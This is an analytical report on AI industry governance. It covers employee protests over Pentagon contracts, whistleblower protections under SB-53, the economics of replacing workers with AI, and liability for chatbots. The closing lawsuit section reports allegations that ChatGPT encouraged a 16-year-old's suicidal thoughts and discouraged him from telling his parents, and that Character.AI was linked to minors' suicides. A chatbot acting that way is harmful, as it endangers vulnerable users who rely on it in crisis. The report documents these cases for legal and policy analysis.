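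The day after the open letter appeared, Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI said its own Pentagon contract, agreed the same day, protected those limits, though some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal.

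Google's staff tried again in April. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents were among those who signed a new letter. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google could not monitor how the military used its models on isolated classified networks. Google signed the contract within days. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that the contract bars autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance without human oversight, but gives Google no power to "control or veto" lawful government decisions. Turner describes the deal as restricting neither use. Even if IBTimes UK's account is right, Google can do little to enforce the limits.

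Turner had also sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. It went to policy staff and, Turner says, received no further attention. His account relies partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. He quit, and others followed. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's resignation in June, and *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported research engineer Sofia Liguori's resignation in October.

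None of these departures came close to the threat Turner had hoped for. He had tried to persuade Dean, who signed a court brief supporting Anthropic but, as far as Turner could tell, did not use his position to stop Google's deal. Dean left in August to found a start-up, and no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met him several times to try to keep him, so Pichai would probably have taken a threat from Dean in April very seriously.

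Refusing was also riskier for Google in 2026 than in 2018. Google lost one contract when it gave up Maven, but by 2026 the government had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing similar terms. In the formula above, the profit from going ahead now included avoiding punishment, so the same number of resignations had less influence on the decision.

DeepMind's London staff have since turned to a union. They want Google to promise not to develop technology whose primary purpose is to hurt people, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. They have considered "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve products such as Gemini. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that two unions applied on 12 November for a ballot covering about 1,000 people, after talks with managers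 failed. The company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number at 1,200 and reports that the company worries so much about losing staff that it has had no layoffs in years. But DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union could negotiate only over matters such as hours and holiday pay. If the lawyers are right, winning the ballot would give staff no formal say over military contracts.

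### Whether shares turn employees into investors

Staff may also stop wanting to restrain their company. "Amoral drift" is Hart and Zingales's term for the way market pressure wears down a company's social aims. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that at AI developers this pressure comes less from ordinary shareholders than from employees and suppliers who own shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders".

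1. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, whom they saw as the main threat to their missions.
2. Start-ups rarely have enough cash to pay for scarce skills, so they offer shares as well.
3. Someone who earns only a salary prefers a stable employer, because a risky strategy could cost them their job and would bring them little if it succeeded. Shares that might make them rich give them a reason to favour the risk.
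4. Unlike most investors, these employees can cripple the company by leaving, so the board has to listen to them.

The main evidence is the staff revolt that helped restore Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's employees were due to sell shares to outside investors, some of whom considered marking the company's value down to zero after the board dismissed him. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. The note suggests that employees had a financial motive for supporting Altman, but acknowledges that this is speculative. They may also have liked him, distrusted the board or feared that OpenAI would collapse.

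DeepMind's founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 because they worried about what it would do with their inventions. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed.

Owning shares should influence employees more in some decisions than in others. An employee who owned 0.01% of OpenAI in early 2024 had shares worth $8 million, which gave them a strong reason to save the company. The same employee would gain only $1,460 from the extra $14.6 million in the launch example. But if investors took a delay as a sign of trouble and cut OpenAI's value by 1%, the employee would lose $80,000. Share pay should therefore give staff a strong interest in the company's survival and valuation, but much less interest in any one product.

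The protests over military contracts fit this pattern, although they might look like evidence against the note. Many of the signatories probably owned shares, but each Pentagon deal was worth at most $200 million, which is little for Google, so opposing it cost them almost nothing as investors. The large sums that Anthropic's employees give to charity are better evidence that shareholding staff care about more than their own wealth, though people who plan to give their shares away still want the price to rise.

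Shares can even make it easier for employees to leave once they can sell them, as Anthropic's staff now partly can. An employee who already has several million dollars can better afford to resign on principle than one still waiting for shares to vest.

The note considers paying staff more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if its AI causes accidents. But someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had drifted from its mission might measure it generously. Any harm might also appear long after the usual three-year period. Developers could instead pay staff more in cash and raise the money through bonds that cost them less if they keep to their mission, but few investors want such bonds.

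### OpenAI's exit terms and the right to warn

OpenAI used employees' shares to discourage criticism. In May 2024 Vox revealed that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or risk losing their vested shares, which for some made up most of their wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within a week the company dropped the clause and began releasing most former employees from their promises.

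In June a group of current and former employees, mostly from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage that the California Assembly quoted, they wrote that AI companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings when other routes had failed.

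People were still calling for an end to such agreements two years later. When Liguori left DeepMind, she published a contract that barred researchers for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is now looking to amend these clauses, including in existing contracts. Publicity changed both companies' restrictions on speech much faster than it changed their products.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

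On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build self-improving superintelligence. He also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

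Coxon gave up shares when he left Anthropic after four months, because staff had to stay for six before any vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). His case counts against the idea that pay in shares always secures loyalty, but he still owned shares in OpenAI and had worked only a few months towards the ones he lost. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners later.

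Four days after the announcement, Amodei published his call for pacing. Altman had ruled out a 2026 listing the day before, citing safety, but he does not mention Coxon in the remarks Estrada quotes. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind. Coxon's warning probably made it harder for the companies to stay silent that week. The evidence that he changed their plans is weaker, since both companies had already paused some testing over the summer.

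### What California's SB-53 protects

California's SB-53, passed in September 2025, addresses some of the demands in the right-to-warn letter. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a court could read this definition to cover most people who work on safety and security, or only a small team.

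- **Catastrophic risk.** The employee must reasonably believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public. The danger has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also help to make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control.
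- **A breach of SB-53.** One example is a developer that ignores its own published safety framework. Older California law also protects every other employee who reports a violation to the authorities or to someone in the company with power to investigate it.

Covered employees can report concerns to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least quarterly with officers and directors, except those accused in them. These reports could provide the red flags that Delaware judges look for in oversight claims.

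The law forbids contracts that prevent these disclosures, and it helps employees who sue over retaliation. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. A court can order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees. The state's fine is at most $10,000, which LawAI considers far too small to deter a large developer, so the threat of a private lawsuit matters more.

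California's SB-53 does not protect whistleblowers who are contractors or outside evaluators, although developers rely on both groups to test models. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to the California Assembly. The law also does not explicitly protect warnings to the public, even in an emergency, and the attorney general has no clear duty to act on a danger that involves no legal violation.

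These limits would have excluded most of the protests at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon spoke to the public and alleged no violation. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who objected to a legal military contract could not rely on that part of the law. DeepMind's London researchers, whose contracts are not under California law, could not use the law at all.

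## Decisions to replace workers with AI

Engineers who can train leading models can bargain by threatening to leave for another developer, but that threat is no use to call-centre agents whose employer hopes to manage without them. Most of the jobs that AI could take over are at companies that use AI rather than develop it, and the directors of these companies have very wide legal discretion to cut jobs. Whether they do so depends largely on whether the cuts are profitable and when the costs of cutting appear.

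### What a job cut saves and costs

Suppose an insurer employs 100 people to answer customers' questions, each costing $60,000 a year including benefits, and considers replacing them with an AI system. The table shows one possible outcome, in millions of dollars.

| Item | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits saved | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| AI system and people to supervise it | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
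| Severance and installation | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Customers lost through worse service | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
| Lost know-how | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Remaining staff quit or work less well | −0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| **Total** | **0.5** | **0** | **−1.0** |

The insurer can work out wages, severance and the price of the AI system from its payroll and contracts. These add up to a gain of $9.5 million over three years. It has to guess the losses from worse service, lost know-how and unhappy staff. In this example those losses are $10 million, so cutting the jobs loses the insurer $0.5 million overall. If they were half as large, it would gain $4.5 million.

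Know-how is particularly hard to value. An experienced claims handler may know that one repair firm regularly overcharges, but may never have written it down. An insurer that replaces the handler may not notice the loss even after it pays the firm's next inflated bill.

The next quarter's results will look better than the three-year total. Wages fall by $1.5 million a quarter and the system costs $0.5 million, so profit rises by about $1 million before severance and the early losses. Many companies publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out severance as a one-off expense. Dissatisfied customers may not leave until their policies come up for renewal, and the accounts won't record why they left. A manager under pressure to meet a profit forecast therefore has the same reason to cut staff as to cut research spending.

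The insurer could instead stop replacing people who leave. If 20 of the 100 left in a year, it would save $1.2 million annually without paying severance, and it could start hiring again if the system performed badly. This is slower than layoffs, but the insurer can learn how well the system works while it still employs people who can do the job without it.

There is some evidence that job cuts make the remaining staff less productive. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes a study of millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by listed American companies over five years. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews overall, and companies whose staff felt worse about AI were also less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs make employees fear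 the tools they are supposed to adopt.

That is plausible, since few people will help improve a system they expect to replace them. But a struggling company may have both miserable staff and low productivity for reasons unrelated to AI. Cai's *Mixed Signals* reports a similar pattern from Columbia Business School research, in which employers affected by generative AI hired less, and their employees worried more about their jobs and rated their chief executives lower.

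### How share prices responded

On average, investors have not rewarded executives for announcing AI layoffs. If they did, executives might accept the later costs. In the study that Ma described in Fortune, the average share-price response to AI layoffs was close to zero, and the response to more than half of the announcements was negative or close to zero. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs found share prices fell by an average of 2% when companies attributed recent layoffs to benign causes such as automation. Investors had usually welcomed such restructuring in the past.

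Ma thinks the weak response reflects the hidden costs of layoffs. Investors may also have expected the cuts already, or taken them as a sign of weak sales that offset the savings. An average near zero fits all three explanations, but it is evidence against the idea that a company can reliably raise its share price by mentioning AI when it lays people off.

CNBC followed 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. According to Briefs, 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026, down about 25% on average. That average excludes the ten companies whose shares had not fallen. It also covers periods of different lengths, during which other events could also have affected share prices. Salesforce's shares fell about 32% after it cut 4,000 support jobs, but investors also feared that AI would compete with its software. TechNews' *「AI 降本」淪票房毒藥？* (2026) reports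 that the research firm Gartner found that layoffs did not improve companies' returns on AI.

Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, is the best-known exception. In February 2026 it cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its shares jumped. Dorsey said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, *The AI Layoff Trap*, 2026). Block announced the cut alongside its quarterly results, so the layoffs may not fully explain the jump. Even so, one large rise could influence other chief executives more than the average share-price reaction, which few of them have seen.

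### Employers that changed their minds

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, found that worse service could offset part of the saving from AI. In February 2024 it said that its new chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the chatbot to add $40 million to that year's profit. Klarna's own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later, mainly because it did not replace people who left.

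In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it continued to automate most of the work. Later that year it said its chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 agents and had saved $60 million.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this before the national workplace tribunal, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had not properly considered whether it still needed the jobs. It apologised and let the employees choose whether to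 stay in their roles, move to others or leave.

The bank misjudged the volume of work, which the affected employees could see for themselves, while Klarna misjudged quality, which is harder to measure. The bank also reversed its decision within weeks, when those employees were still available. A company that discovers a problem two years later must recruit and train replacements.

Surveys suggest that many other employers regret replacing workers with AI. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that in some studies about a third of companies that tried to do so had rehired some of the workers or regretted the decision. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) cites a higher figure from the consultancy Forrester, which says that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Forrester also expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, by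 hiring abroad or at lower wages.

Regret is an imprecise measure, and Forrester's figure for reversals is a forecast. Rehiring also does not prove that a cut lost money. If the insurer dismissed 100 people and later hired 50 for $45,000 each, its annual wage bill would still be $3.75 million lower. Shareholders could gain from a decision that managers regretted, while rehired workers would earn a quarter less.

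### How many "AI layoffs" had other causes

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that employers cited AI for 7% of cuts in January 2026 and 40% in May. The 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May were the most in any month since the firm began tracking AI as a reason in 2023.

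Employers then cited AI much less until November, when they cited it for 20,992 job cuts, more than 16 times the October number. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives a total of 142,393 AI cuts for January to November, or 21% of all announced cuts. Such large swings suggest that the monthly count depends heavily on a few big employers. Technology companies had dominated earlier AI cuts, but most of the November cuts came from other industries. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to use automation to reduce its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030.

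American employers lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people in a typical month, so the cuts they attributed to AI were less than 1% of the total. Announced cuts for all reasons were 41% lower in the first 11 months of 2026 than a year earlier, and unemployment was 4.1% in October, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Hiring plans were up 36% for the year, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026).

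Nobody knows what share of the cuts blamed on AI would have happened without it. An employer may cite AI because a system already does the work, because it expects one to do so soon, or because it needs money to buy one. Ma found that some companies dismissed staff to free up cash before investing in AI. Executives may also prefer talking about AI to admitting that they hired too many people or that sales are weak. Sherwood News says AI may be "investor-friendly shorthand" for ordinary cost-cutting. *Attention Asymmetry in AI Layoff Discourse on X* (2026) cites Altman as acknowledging that technology executives often use AI as cover for cuts they would have made anyway.

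At the end of 2025, Goldman Sachs judged AI's role in layoffs across the economy to be "modest and unproven", as Lichtenberg (2025) puts it in *What CEOs say about AI and what they mean about layoffs*. AI has improved a great deal since then, so that judgment may already be out of date. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports a useful test from Challenger and the labour data firm Lightcast, which say an employer's plan must name the work that AI changes. Commonwealth Bank's announcement would have passed that test, so an employer also needs to check that the work has gone away.

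Layoff counts can also understate the effect of AI because they omit jobs that companies never advertise. *Attention Asymmetry* cites findings that early-career employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by up to 16%, and that people aged 22 to 25 have become 14% less likely to find work. Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring may explain part of these declines.

Call centres are among the most likely places to find an effect of AI on employment, since chatbots can do much of the work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that researchers study customer support, where they say thousands of companies are replacing agents with AI at the same time. Even there, a fall in employment in rich countries would not prove that AI was the cause, because companies also move this work to cheaper countries.

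People who lose their jobs, whatever the cause, have less to spend until they find work that pays as well. This also affects other companies, because these workers are their customers.

### Ten companies and their customers

Suppose ten companies each employ one worker for a wage of 15. An AI system could do the job for 5, saving each company 10. Each worker spends 12 at the ten companies, divided equally among them. A dismissed worker finds no other income and stops this spending. A company that automates alone saves 10 and loses 1.2 in sales, so it gains 8.8, while each of the others loses 1.2. If all ten automate, each saves 10 but loses 12 in sales, leaving it 2 worse off than if none had automated.

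Each company is still better off by 8.8 if it automates, whatever the others do. One that keeps its worker while the other nine automate loses 10.8 in sales and saves nothing. This is the same kind of trap as the race between developers, except that here the companies harm one another by leaving their customers with less to spend. An investor who owned shares in all ten would want them not to automate, but shareholders who owned only one would want it to.

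Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas turned this idea into a general model.

1. A sector has N identical companies. Each chooses what fraction α of its jobs to automate, and saves s on each one, which is the wage w minus the cost of AI.
2. The easiest jobs go first. Each further job is harder to automate, at a rate set by k.
3. Dismissed workers recover a fraction η of their lost income from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products, so each automated job removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)w of demand.
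4. Companies share demand equally, so each one loses only ℓ/N in sales from a job it automates.

A company keeps automating until the difficulty of the next job, kα, equals what it gains from it. When both results below lie between 0 and 1, the company chooses

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k,

whereas the companies' combined profit would be highest at

α = (s − ℓ)/k.

The difference between them is **ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k**.

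The model gives these results for seven companies when AI costs 30% of the wage, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k equals the wage. The last two columns are percentages of the original wage bill.

| Who chooses | Jobs automated | Gain in each company's profit | Income workers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The companies together, to maximise profit | 35% | 6.1% | 24.5% |
| Each company alone | 65% | 1.6% | 45.5% |

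Competition costs the companies about three-quarters of the profit they could have made from automation and nearly doubles the workers' losses. More competitors make the problem worse, because each company bears a smaller share of the lost demand. A monopolist would bear all of it, so it would automate only as much as was good for its profits. AI that produces more than a human worker also increases this excess automation, because each company automates further to take sales from the others, and these gains cancel out when they all do it.

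An agreement between companies to limit automation would have to include almost all of them. In the ten-company example, nine would have to take part before holding back was in their joint interest, and each could gain 8.8 by breaking its promise. Giving workers shares in the profits narrows the gap in the model but doesn't close it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a universal basic income would raise living standards without changing any company's incentive to automate, because everyone would receive the same amount whether or not they had lost a job.

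Their preferred remedy is a tax on each automated job, equal to the loss it imposes on other companies. In this example, the tax would be 10.8. A company that automated alone would save 10, lose 1.2 in sales and pay 10.8 in tax, so it would keep its worker. The government would need to know how many jobs each company had automated, and companies might move the work abroad to avoid the tax.

### New jobs, lower prices and other spending

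The most dramatic results depend on dismissed workers finding little new income. If workers in the ten-company example recovered half of their lost income, each job cut would remove only 6 of demand, and every company would gain 4 when all of them automated. The companies lose as a group only if workers recover less than a sixth of their lost income. With the smoother costs of the general model, some excess automation remains as long as η is below 1. But if η rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in the seven-company case, the excess would be fairly small, with companies automating 69% of jobs when 60% would be best for them jointly.

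Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that companies would automate too little if workers moved to better-paid jobs. They consider such moves unlikely because studies of earlier layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. But those studies followed the people who lost their jobs. Total spending could recover even if those people's earnings never did, because new jobs might go to others.

Another model, presented in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), shows how unemployment could rise even when most dismissed workers find new jobs. In its main simulation, AI costs 70% of a human wage. Companies expand from 250 positions to 312, and 94% of the people they dismiss work again at some point. Unemployment still rises by 4.1 percentage points because companies also fill many vacancies with AI. The result depends on the chosen costs and hiring rules, so it shows only that this can happen.

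Lower prices could compensate customers. If AI lets companies produce more, the same income buys more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure of welfare omits this gain, which may be worth a lot to people who keep their jobs but very little to people without a wage.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of the savings from automation in the sector. If they spent half of their profits there, each company in the table would automate 61% of its jobs instead of 65%, still far more than the 35% that would be best for the companies as a group. Owners might instead spend or invest in other industries, whose workers would then have more money, and a central bank could cut interest rates to support spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one sector also ignores the harm that layoffs do to other sectors.

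The trap is therefore a reasonable warning about very rapid automation, but a poor description of the economy in 2026. Its distinctive sign would be profits falling across an industry while companies replaced large numbers of workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale needed to test this.

### What worker representation changes

Employees with a formal role in decisions can raise the cost of job cuts or make managers reconsider them. A 1994 change to Germany's rules on employee board seats let researchers measure the effect. Stock corporations founded before August 1994 had to reserve a third of their board seats for workers even if they had fewer than 500 employees, while similar companies founded later did not.

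In *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining compared companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors invested more in buildings and equipment, outsourced less and employed somewhat more skilled workers. Wages were not clearly higher, and there was no clear effect on profits. The results contradict the fear that giving workers power drives investment away. They also suggest that a company with worker directors might buy AI and keep more of its staff to work with it. But the study covered older technology in fairly small companies, and worker directors with a third of the seats cannot block job cuts that the other directors want.

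Works councils, which employees elect at their workplace, have more direct influence over new technology. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, as many AI tools can. Since 2021, the law has also made it easier for councils that have to assess AI to call in an expert at the employer's expense. The council cannot forbid large job cuts, but it can insist on compensation for those who lose their jobs. In the insurer's calculation, this would raise severance and delay the savings.

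The evidence on whether works councils hold technology back is mixed. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found in 2019 that German workplaces with councils generally had less digital technology, but that councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. Employees may welcome machines that reduce physical strain but resist those that threaten their jobs. The surveys covered workplaces at a single point in time, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the result.

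Unions can also negotiate over AI directly. In July 2025, members of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, approved a contract with video game companies after a strike of almost a year. The contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before using AI to copy their voice or movements, explain what the copy is for, and pay for it. Performers can suspend their consent during a strike, so companies cannot use the copies to keep working without them. These terms make it more expensive to replace performers with copies of themselves, but they do not guarantee anyone a job, and they give performers less protection against synthetic voices that don't imitate a specific person.

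At Commonwealth Bank, the union achieved more with evidence that calls were rising than with a rule about AI. It could present that evidence to a tribunal while the 45 employees still worked there. Its case would have been weaker if the voice bot had really reduced the calls.

Representation also does much less for people who have not yet been hired. *Displacement Is Endogenous* reports a simulation in which AI reduced human employment by 12 jobs when companies could dismiss people and by 5 when dismissals were banned. Jobs were still lost under the ban because companies continued to fill vacancies with AI. An employer can keep a promise of no layoffs and still stop hiring school-leavers.

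## Regulation and liability in the decision to release

Unions and works councils can make it more expensive to replace staff, but they have little reason to bargain for strangers whom a product might harm. These strangers depend mainly on the law, which can make a company pay for the harm or stop it from launching the product.

### Four ways the law affects a launch

In the launch example, launching now causes an expected $30 million of harm, and waiting three months reduces that to $3 million. The developer pays a share L of the harm. Waiting is more profitable only if L is above 0.74, and at L = 0.2 launching now earns the developer $14.6 million more than waiting. The law can affect this choice in four ways.

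1. After an accident, victims can sue for damages. The more they recover, the higher L is.
2. A regulator can fine a developer for launching without the required safeguards, even if nobody gets hurt. At L = 0.2, the developer waits if the fine multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds $14.6 million.
3. A developer may have to publish test results or report accidents. This costs it little directly, but customers, investors and courts may act on what they learn.
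4. The law can forbid a launch until a regulator approves it.

A duty to warn investors requires a company to disclose only the harm that shareholders would bear. At L = 0.2, that is $6 million of the expected $30 million, and an accurate prospectus can omit the other $24 million. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the prospectus treats job losses and rogue agents only as risks to Anthropic. Chakravorti, who keeps a register of 103 AI risks, wants the company to publish a second document on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

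Anthropic's prospectus warns that the company's public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation", and its lawyers might advise against making them. A company that has described a danger would find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it. The threat of lawsuits may therefore make developers less open as well as more careful.

### Why developers pay for only part of the harm

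Suppose an accident does $300 million of harm. Victims sue over only $240 million of it, because some never learn that an AI system was involved and others lost too little to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. They win half the time, and when they do, the developer can pay only $120 million. On average it pays $60 million, a fifth of the harm, so L is 0.2.

Courts could make up for the missing lawsuits by awarding more than the victims lost. If the developer could pay any award, L would be 0.4, and damages of about 1.85 times the victims' losses would raise it to 0.74. But a developer with only $120 million can't pay more than that, however large the award.

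Character.AI is an example of a developer with little left to pay claims. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, reports that it declared bankruptcy while facing several lawsuits over the deaths of minors. The winning bid for its platform was about $32 million. In an American bankruptcy, people with injury claims are usually paid after secured lenders.

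Contracts and statutes can also cap what a company pays. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a customer at $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is more. Courts do not always enforce such limits when someone has died, and the terms do not bind people who never accepted them. A statute can limit those people's claims too, as Congress did in 1957 when it capped the nuclear industry's liability at a time when insurers would not cover a major accident.

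Insurance lets a developer pay for more harm than its own money would cover, but it can also make the developer less careful. At L = 1, an insurer that could inspect the safeguards would charge about $30 million if the developer launched now and $3 million if it waited, so the developer would wait. An insurer that could not inspect them would charge the same either way, so the developer would earn $20 million more by launching now.

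*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, warns that this could happen with AI. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' precautions. CSIS recommends a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on one in aviation, which would at least help insurers estimate the risks. That may not be enough for a catastrophe. Nolan reported that Anthropic doubts the whole insurance industry could cover one.

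### When approval works better than liability

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell argued that lawsuits work well when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. He argued that safety rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or would probably escape being sued. AI developers know far more about their models than any government does, which favors lawsuits, but none of them could pay for a catastrophe, which favors rules.

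An approval rule works at any value of L, because a developer cannot release without approval even if it is willing to pay damages. Under liability alone, a developer that fears losing customers to a faster competitor waits only if L exceeds 1.48, so it would launch even if it had to compensate every victim in full. If both companies need approval, neither can take the other's customers by skipping the safeguards.

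But the regulator may get the decision wrong. If the chance of an accident from launching now is 3% instead of 10%, launching is worth $91 million overall and waiting $77 million, so a regulator that insisted on the three-month delay would waste $14 million. Officials may insist anyway, because the public blames them more for accidents they allowed than for useful products they held up. Or they may come to rely on the developer's experts and approve too much.

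### Whether a chatbot is a product

American product liability law can make a company pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the company was not careless. It generally does not cover services or ideas, so a reader who is hurt by following a book's bad advice usually cannot sue the publisher for selling a defective book. Chatbots have features of products, services and ideas.

The best-known ruling concerns Sewell Setzer, a Florida boy who started using Character.AI shortly after he turned 14 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that Character.AI is a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

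Under this distinction, a family can sue because an app failed to check its users' ages, but not because a character expressed a harmful opinion. Many cases will fall between the two. For example, a chatbot's tendency to pose as a real person is part of its design, but users encounter it only through what it writes.

Conway also rejected the defendants' free-speech argument at that stage. According to Futurism, she said they had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" (a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots). She dismissed only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, stresses that Google and the founders had to remain in the case. This affects L because Google can pay awards that Character.AI could not.

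Law professor Eric Goldman was more cautious, warning in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this might give plaintiffs "false hope". A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Garcia still had to prove hers. She never had to do so at trial, because the defendants agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with several families, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. The settlement spared the families a trial but also meant that no appeals court would review Conway's reasoning.

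Other developers still dispute that chatbots are products under product liability law. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its California cases, and the National Law Review predicts that this label will decide the product liability claims if the court accepts it. In a suit over another suicide, Google argued that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's constantly changing answers, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

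Calling a chatbot a service may not protect its developer for long. The law firm Epstein Becker Green describes a suit that the insurer Nippon Life brought against OpenAI in March 2026, after someone used ChatGPT to conduct a legal case without a lawyer. Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence. If courts accept such claims, a developer could avoid the rules for manufacturers but still be held to professional standards.

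### Proving that a chatbot caused a death

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. In a filing quoted by the think tank AEI, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to contact crisis services or people he trusted. Both accounts could be true, since the conversations went on for months. A jury would have to decide whether Adam would have lived without those conversations, which is very difficult to know about any one person.

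Other families have sued despite this difficulty. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) counted at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of the ten had died by suicide. By July 2026, OpenAI alone faced at least 50 suits, according to MLex, a legal news service. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* describes a newer case about a 13-year-old who used Google's Gemini on a laptop from her school, so neither she nor her parents had chosen the product.

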